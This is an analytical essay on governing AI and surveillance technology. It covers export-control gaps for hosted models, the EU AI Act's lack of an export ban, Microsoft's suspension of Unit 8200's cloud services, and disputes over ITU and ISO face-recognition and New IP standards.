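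American law raises the same difficulty. BIS has long treated remote access as a service outside its rules, and its November 2026 exception concerns computing power for companies from embargoed countries. Putting the ministry on the Entity List would restrict shipments to it but probably not the model's answers. A provision in the 2024 proposals would have solved this by requiring Americans to get a licence to "support" any foreign-security end user that BIS had named on the Entity List. The export rules already count performing a service as support, and the provision depended on who the customer was, so it would have applied even when no product crossed a border.

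Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI policy has concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, though armies already use AI for both. They doubt that limits on computing power or model weights can prevent these uses. They would rather keep personal data out of the training of commercial models and keep those models separate from military systems. Their criticism fits the ministry's request, but removing personal data from training would do little to prevent this surveillance, because the ministry would supply the intercepted messages itself. Keeping commercial models away from interception agencies would stop this use, if sellers could identify those agencies among their customers.

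An end-use promise is easier to enforce for a hosted model than for chips, because the seller can log and search every request and close the account. But the seller has to be willing to check the logs. A ministry that buys access will want confidentiality, and a seller that grants it can't check much. A front company could also hold the account for the ministry.

The ministry can also replace the hosted model by downloading the weights of an open model and running them on its 750 chips, where no seller can see how the model is used. If one company refuses to provide the hosted model while another sells the chips, the refusal may only hide the work. The same officials should review all three requests together, but at present the requests would probably go to different companies, and perhaps only one would reach a licensing office.

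### Exporting what the EU bans at home

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI in Europe. These include reading the emotions of pupils or employees, except for medical or safety reasons, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The Act also bans sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, religion or political opinions, apart from some police sorting of lawfully acquired data. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

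The AI Act applies to systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output people use there. A European company may therefore develop an emotion reader for classrooms and sell it to a foreign ministry, unless the dual-use regulation stops it. That regulation covers covert surveillance, so it is unlikely to apply to a visible camera at the front of a classroom. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the Act to companies in the EU that sell banned systems abroad, but the final law left this out.

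European law already treats some other goods more consistently. The EU's anti-torture regulation bans exports to any country of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs. The ban applies even if the buyer could get the equipment elsewhere.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that some of its limits reflect European choices, and that another democracy may strike a different balance. This is persuasive for live face recognition, which European police may use with permission. An export ban would deny police in a country with good courts a tool that the EU allows its own police, so case-by-case review would suit this technology better. The reply is much weaker for software that guesses people's religion from their faces. European legislators banned that because of what it does to people, and it does the same to people in other countries.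 Extending the ban to exports would follow from the complicity argument. It would also apply equally to every destination, so no foreign government could complain that Europe had judged its political system.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli army show how a company can judge a customer by its conduct where export law doesn't. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held some 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. People from the unit told the reporters that officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets.

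Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, it said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired outside lawyers and examined its own records. It found evidence supporting parts of the report, including how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. In September, Microsoft switched off those services for the unit but kept its other contracts with Israel.

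No export authority was involved, because renting out storage didn't require a licence. Microsoft judged the conduct of one agency rather than that of the Israeli state. Israel's rating as a democracy would have been little help, because most of the people whose calls the agency recorded were Palestinians who can't vote in Israeli elections.

An Israeli official could object that an elected government, answerable to its own courts, should decide how to gather intelligence against armed groups that have killed its citizens. Microsoft was unelected and had only partial evidence. But it left Israel free to record phone calls and declined only to store them, as a landlord may refuse to rent out a building for a purpose the lease prohibits. The objection would be stronger if Microsoft had no competitors. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the August article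 and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, and an Israeli official said that the army's operations had not suffered.

Microsoft's refusal probably protected few people, at least at first. It ended the company's own contribution, as the complicity argument requires, and showed other providers that they could refuse too. If Amazon and Google had adopted and enforced the same rule, the unit would have had to build its own storage, which takes longer and costs more.

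The case also weakens the excuse that a provider can't know what its customers do. Microsoft found enough in its own accounts to act without reading the unit's data. When an intelligence agency rents thousands of terabytes and pays for AI services to process them, that is as clear a warning sign as most of those the Council of the European Union lists for exporters. A government that extended the duty to investigate to hosted services could require providers to ask such a customer what it is storing, and to stop serving it if it won't answer.

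## Whether a state's values should count when technical standards are set

The engineers who write a technical standard for surveillance cameras decide what a system records about a face and how other systems can search for that face. Some of them work for companies on the Entity List. Export licensing doesn't cover their committees' work, so governments need another way to decide whether it matters who proposes a standard.

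### Who writes the standards

| Body | Who takes part | Who approves a standard |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 193 states and about 900 companies, universities and other organisations | States, by consensus |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | One national body per country | The national bodies |
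| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Engineers and companies | Volunteers who join a ballot |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone | Participants, by rough consensus |

The ITU is a UN agency that began in 1865 as a telegraph union. Wouters, in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, explains that its study groups bring together experts from governments and companies and usually take about two years to produce a standard. Companies increasingly write the drafts, but only states can vote. Most drafts go through a quick process, in which the ITU posts the finished text for four weeks and it becomes a standard if nobody raises a problem. A text with implications for policy or regulation should go through the traditional process, in which the ITU consults governments for months and a government that objects can block approval.

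ISO covers almost every industry and the IEC covers electrical technology. America's national standards body is private, while China's is a government agency. The IEEE is a professional association. The IETF, which maintains the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership, and its protocols succeed only if software developers choose to use them.

Anyone can join the IETF, but not everyone has the time or the money to travel to its meetings. *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites figures showing that 38.9 per cent of participants at IETF meetings came from the United States and 9.7 per cent from China. Chinese companies therefore have an ordinary reason to prefer the ITU, where every state has one vote and American firms start with no advantage.

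### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

All these bodies describe their standards as voluntary, but governments and buyers can make them compulsory. The simplest way is procurement. If a city's tender for cameras cites a standard, a company that doesn't follow it loses the contract.

Trade law adds to the pressure to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country that copies the international standard is presumed to be acting fairly, while one that wants stricter rules may have to defend them. According to OHCHR, the WTO's approach effectively recognises only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international standard-setters. An ITU standard on face recognition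 would therefore carry more legal weight than a similar one from a group of engineers.

Legislators can also leave the details of a law to a standards body. The EU's AI Act does this, as ITU's *Comparative study* (2025) explains. The European committees CEN and CENELEC write standards for the Act at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to standards that form part of EU law.

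A poorer country may adopt a standard because it has nobody to write an alternative. Richard Wingfield, then head of legal at the campaign group Global Partners Digital, said this was why African states tended to go along with what China and the ITU proposed. He was speaking about a face-recognition draft that had been in the ITU for two years before most people heard of it.

### The face-recognition draft

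In October 2017 the ITU's study group on multimedia received a proposal to start work on requirements for face-recognition systems, according to the ITU's *F.FRSReqs* (2017). That November the ITU registered what appears to be the same project as *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*. Wouters names China Telecom, a state-owned company, as the proposer. The public learned of the draft in December 2019 from leaked documents, which the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* described along with proposals on video monitoring and on city and vehicle surveillance. The companies behind these proposals included ZTE and Dahua. BIS had put Dahua on the Entity List two months earlier.

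The draft required systems to store people's facial features in a database, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), a submission by a Washington technology think tank. The draft also suggested uses, such as police checks in public places, recording when employees arrive at work, and comparing a national list of fugitives with the local population. Critics said it had crossed from technical specification into policy, because engineers don't need a list of uses to make two cameras work together.

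In spring 2020 the European Commission objected that the draft had no safeguards for privacy or personal data, so nobody could implement it lawfully in the EU. It also argued that a text with such political implications should go through the traditional approval process. The ITU moved the draft to that process in March 2020 and confirmed the move in June, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The United States, Canada and Australia shared the Commission's concerns and doubted that the ITU had a mandate to set such rules. Romania wanted governments to agree on ethical limits before anyone standardised the technology.

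Britain first tried to change the text, and the ITU lists its proposals and comments from June 2020. That December, at a meeting chaired by one of its own employees, China Telecom again asked the group to accept the draft. Twenty EU states, the Commission, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan refused. In April 2021 Britain proposed deleting the project, and 19 European countries and the EU made a similar proposal, which appears in ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). The group agreed that month to stop work on the project.

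The ITU therefore never adopted the draft. The change of process probably mattered a lot, because the text could have passed within weeks under the quick process if governments had not been paying attention. Outsiders still can't easily check the arguments, since the ITU restricts the European paper to its members.

The ITU did adopt other surveillance standards. At the April 2021 meeting that ended the face-recognition project, the same group finished standards on software-defined cameras, processing surveillance video close to the camera, and testing video-surveillance networks. It sent all three through the quick process and began four new projects, according to ITU's *SG16 results* (2021). ITU's *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019) covers services that analyse large amounts of video and sensor data to detect events and predict future ones. ITU's *Requirements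 for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022) grades cameras by how much analysis they can do.

The group's terms of reference, in ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*, justify this work by the industry's growth, citing a forecast that the market for visual surveillance would rise from about $37 billion in 2018 to $68 billion in 2023. Security and privacy share one line in a list of topics to study.

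It is unclear which countries have used these standards. The Financial Times reported, citing experts, that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. That is plausible, but no public register lists the laws and tenders that rely on each standard. OHCHR found that nobody systematically monitors how standards affect human rights after they are adopted.

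Chinese police didn't need the ITU's approval to record ethnicity. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that the trade publication IPVM found a code for ethnicity in a 2017 Chinese surveillance standard that Dahua and Hikvision helped write. A 2020 standard, which the face-recognition company Yitu helped write, sorts faces by skin colour. The European objections kept the ITU, a UN agency, from endorsing the practice and kept the draft out of other countries' rulebooks, but foreign police can still buy equipment built to Chinese standards.

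### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to study a new protocol to replace the ones that carry data across the internet. Huawei called it "New IP" and argued that the existing protocols could not support future applications. Internet registries in the Netherlands and Britain replied in February 2020 that engineers were already working on such problems in the IETF and its affiliated research body.

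The EU and Britain saw no evidence that the existing bodies had failed. They feared that duplicating the work would raise costs and stop networks from working together, and that a top-down design would break the internet into locally controlled networks. OHCHR later warned that some recent internet proposals could make it easier for companies and governments to track users and block traffic, because the label on each packet of data would include more about its contents.

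According to ITIF, China failed to get the Asian states to present the plan jointly but persuaded Malaysia to take the lead, and it used technology projects in Africa to gain backing there. About 100 Chinese participants attended a meeting in December 2020, where Burundi spoke in favour of the plan on behalf of ten African countries. Every EU member, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed it. The study group found no consensus at its next full meeting and ended the discussion.

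New IP and the face-recognition draft failed for different reasons. An engineer with no interest in human rights could have rejected New IP because nobody had shown that the internet needed replacing, but might have approved the face-recognition draft because recording skin colour in a consistent format is a workable design.

### Judging only technical merit

ITIF argues that standards should describe how products work and leave values to law. If China got a standard for ethnic profiling adopted, the United States and Britain could refuse to use it, and companies would then ignore it because they could not sell products that follow it in important markets. ITIF thinks that the ITU attracts bad proposals because governments control it, and that open bodies, where engineers from any country can criticise a draft, filter such proposals out.

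The argument about refusal works for a rich country with its own experts. It works less well for a ministry that takes the ITU's text because it has no alternative, or for a supplier that sells mainly to such ministries and doesn't need American customers.

Engineers also make choices that affect rights even when they discuss only performance. The early web protocols did not include encryption, and OHCHR says that this helped governments to build mass-surveillance programmes. After the American programmes came to light in 2013, the IETF declared that pervasive monitoring was an attack which its designs should resist. It had already refused to consider requirements for wiretapping. These decisions were judgements about values, though ITIF cites them as evidence that open bodies take privacy seriously. ISO, the IEC and the ITU accepted that standards are not neutral when they signed a UN declaration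 on gender and standards.

ITIF is right about who should decide, however. Giving governments more control over the IETF because standards affect rights would make it more like the ITU. ITIF itself advises governments to have human-rights experts available to vet proposals, which would be pointless if only technical merit counted.

### Judging the content, whoever wrote it

Under OHCHR's rule, states must not propose or support standards that would probably lead to arbitrary interference with privacy. If a standards body adopts one anyway, states must disregard it, and they must not force companies to apply standards that would undermine human rights. The rule applies to British and Chinese proposals alike, so it fits Beijing's demand that states take part as equals.

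A Chinese delegate could fairly have answered the European Commission that EU data-protection law doesn't bind other countries. Treaties with members on every continent are a better basis for objecting. China has signed the main treaty that protects privacy without ratifying it, but it has been a party to the convention against racial discrimination since 1981. Requiring a police database to store race, with no safeguards, is hard to reconcile with that convention.

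Even so, a reviewer has to know what the data is for. To find out whether a system misidentifies dark-skinned people more often, testers need pictures labelled by skin tone. The same label in a police watchlist helps officers pick out a minority. A sensible standard would allow the label in test data and forbid it in the watchlist, but the reviewer can't tell from the data format alone which use is intended.

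General improvements are harder to judge. The ISO and IEC standard for face recognition in video surveillance, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*, gives guidance on where to place cameras and how to choose the images and size of a watchlist. Better images should mean fewer false matches, which protects innocent people, but they also help secret police identify dissidents. The IEEE (2023) published technical requirements for face-recognition systems two years after the ITU stopped its own project. A reviewer who objected to China Telecom's draft because of its race field and missing safeguards could accept the ISO/IEC and IEEE texts if they had neither fault, but one who objected because the draft made surveillance easier would have to object to these texts too.

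The content test therefore works best on features with few innocent uses, like the "specially designed" products on export-control lists. The effects of other features depend on the buyer, and export licensing and national law can deal with that better.

Standards bodies aren't well equipped to apply the test. The ITU's comparison of eight organisations found that experts often regard human rights as "too political" to discuss, and struggle to translate them into engineering requirements. Membership fees and travel costs keep out civil-society groups. In late 2025, ETSI, a European telecommunications body, was preparing to have its engineers ask at three stages whether a standard was likely to affect human rights, and consult experts if so. Asking this in 2017 might have flagged the face-recognition draft before newspapers reported on it.

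### The Seoul summit

ISO and the IEC do much of their AI work through a joint committee. Its secretariat is American, its first chair worked for Huawei, and it first met in Beijing in 2018. In 2023 the two bodies published a standard on how organisations should manage AI, which auditors can use to certify companies. A shared database now lists more than 700 AI standards and technical reports from the ITU, ISO, the IEC, the IEEE and others, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*.

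On 2 December 2025 the ITU, ISO and the IEC issued a joint statement at a summit in Seoul, where they expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). They promised to take account of the social effects of AI when they write standards, and to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights affect each other, as quoted in ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). This is a real change for organisations whose experts often call the subject too political, but the promises do not oblige a committee to refuse a harmful draft.

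The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* criticises some existing AI standards for deferring to "applicable legal requirements" and not to international human rights. The wording lets the same standard work in every country, and it helps committees reach consensus because no government has to change its law. But it also lets a police force follow the standard while tracking a minority, if national law allows it. Whether the three organisations replace the phrase with a reference to particular treaties would be a fair test of how seriously they take their statement.

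The ITU's secretariat sent its *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) to the January 2026 meeting of the group that advises on ITU standards work, together with the comparison of how other bodies treat human rights. OHCHR has also been drafting a second report, on practical ways to bring human-rights expertise into standards bodies.

### Judging the proposer

A government could go further and discount proposals from states or companies tied to abuse, regardless of their content. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) reported that China's treatment of the Uyghurs was making its standards work look worse. The reasons for this approach are commercial as well as moral, because a company whose design becomes the standard has an advantage over its competitors. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*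 reported that a smart street-light proposal at the ITU closely resembled a ZTE product. Anyone who thinks it wrong to trade with the makers of the Xinjiang systems might also think it wrong to give them this advantage.

A rule based on who proposes a standard also rejects harmless work. The ITU study group that handled the face-recognition draft helps maintain the formats that compress most of the world's video. Chinese engineers contribute to those formats, and their employers' sales to the police don't make the compression methods any worse.

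A proposer's record is more useful for deciding which drafts to read closely than for deciding which to reject. Suppose a committee receives 100 drafts, 20 of them from companies tied to abuse. Five drafts are harmful, and four of those come from these companies. A delegate who studies only the 20 finds four of the five harmful drafts with a fifth of the work. If she rejects all 20, she also throws out 16 harmless ones.

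Rejecting a draft because of its author makes sense when nobody can check the content. In 2018 experts at ISO and the IEC refused to add two encryption methods designed by the US National Security Agency to one of their standards, though nobody had found a practical way to break them. Experts from several allied countries, including Germany, Israel and Japan, distrusted the agency because it had earlier promoted a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a back door. The agency belonged to a democracy, but the experts judged it by its conduct. In the face-recognition draft, by contrast, any reader could see the race field.

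#### How often Chinese proposals succeed

Much of the case for discounting Chinese proposals rests on a fear that China is taking over the standards bodies. Chinese officials have headed the ITU, ISO and the IEC in the past dozen years. China sends the largest delegation to the ITU's study groups, and Huawei alone has reportedly made about 2,000 proposals there.

These figures measure China's effort rather than its results. ITIF, which is critical of Beijing's approach, says that Chinese efforts at the ITU have often been ineffective because the proposals were poorly prepared and lacked broad support. The two best-known proposals failed. But in 2020 the ITU approved standards for financial uses of blockchain that China's central bank and Huawei had helped to develop, and it continued to produce surveillance standards.

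In these few cases, routine technical proposals passed and controversial ones failed once Western governments organised against them. A proper tally would compare how many of each country's proposals are adopted and how much the committees change them first. Without one, the evidence supports watching the ITU closely but does not support the claim that China controls it.

Wouters also points out that Western countries used the same bodies for decades to spread their own rules. He cites Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who found that countries do well in standard-setting when their government and companies take a common position. China coordinates the two more closely than most countries do, and its standardisation law promotes the military use of civilian standards. But coordination between a government and its companies isn't in itself a sign that a proposal is abusive.

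### Standards among like-minded states

The major powers' strategies all mix technical aims with political ones. The American strategy of May 2023 commits the government to a system led by companies and open to all. It also accuses strategic competitors of using standards for autocratic ends and promises closer work with like-minded countries. The AI Action Plan of 2025 criticizes Chinese companies' influence on face-recognition standards and calls for American delegates to promote American values.

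The EU's February 2022 strategy presents standards as a way to spread European democratic values. The EU then changed its law so that only national standards bodies can take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. Foreign companies had been able to vote on these decisions in ETSI. The change limits American companies as well as Chinese ones.

China's outline of October 2021 calls for Chinese experts to play a larger part in international bodies and for Chinese standards to be more compatible with foreign ones, especially in countries that take part in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It also sets a target of converting more than 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones, which the government would have little reason to do if it planned to leave the common system.

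Like-minded states could write standards for face recognition without China, and would probably agree on safeguards faster. But their standards would lose legal weight, because the World Trade Organization's principles expect the bodies that write international standards to be open to all its members. These states would also lose their power to block drafts at the ITU. Twenty-odd governments were able to stop the face-recognition draft there because the ITU needed their consent. If they left, China could get its next draft adopted more easily, and countries that follow the ITU would follow it. The new Shanghai organisation for AI cooperation gives China another place to work on standards.

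The United States once came close to a policy of exclusion by accident. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies didn't know whether they could lawfully discuss technology with Huawei's engineers in standards committees, and some held back while Huawei's engineers kept attending. In June 2020 BIS changed its rules so that American companies could take part fully, and in 2022 it extended the permission to standards work that involves any listed organisation. American policy therefore uses a company's conduct to decide what it may buy, but not whether its engineers may take part in standards work.

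This is a reasonable division, because selling Hikvision a chip helps the company, while sitting on a committee with it lets an American engineer vote against its draft. The drawback is that Chinese delegates can also block Western drafts. Governments can accept that for video formats, where everybody wants agreement. For safeguards on face recognition, like-minded states may have to write stricter rules into their own law, while using their votes in the common bodies to stop anything worse.

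Agreement does not follow regime type either. At a 2024 conference, China, India and Turkey jointly proposed that an ITU group on networks work on "native AI". Many delegates objected that the term was undefined and that the work could exceed the group's mandate, according to Global Partners Digital's *Advocacy Bytes* (2024). The conference still reached consensus, and Global Partners Digital (2024) credits its partners' support for national delegations with some of the gains for human rights.

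That kind of support may achieve more than a new club. The governments most likely to copy ITU standards into policy often have the fewest experts to examine them, and China has courted these governments with infrastructure. The EU already pays consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses to take part in its standards work. Democracies could pay for engineers and privacy lawyers from African and Asian countries to attend the ITU in the same way, and leave them free to vote as they like.
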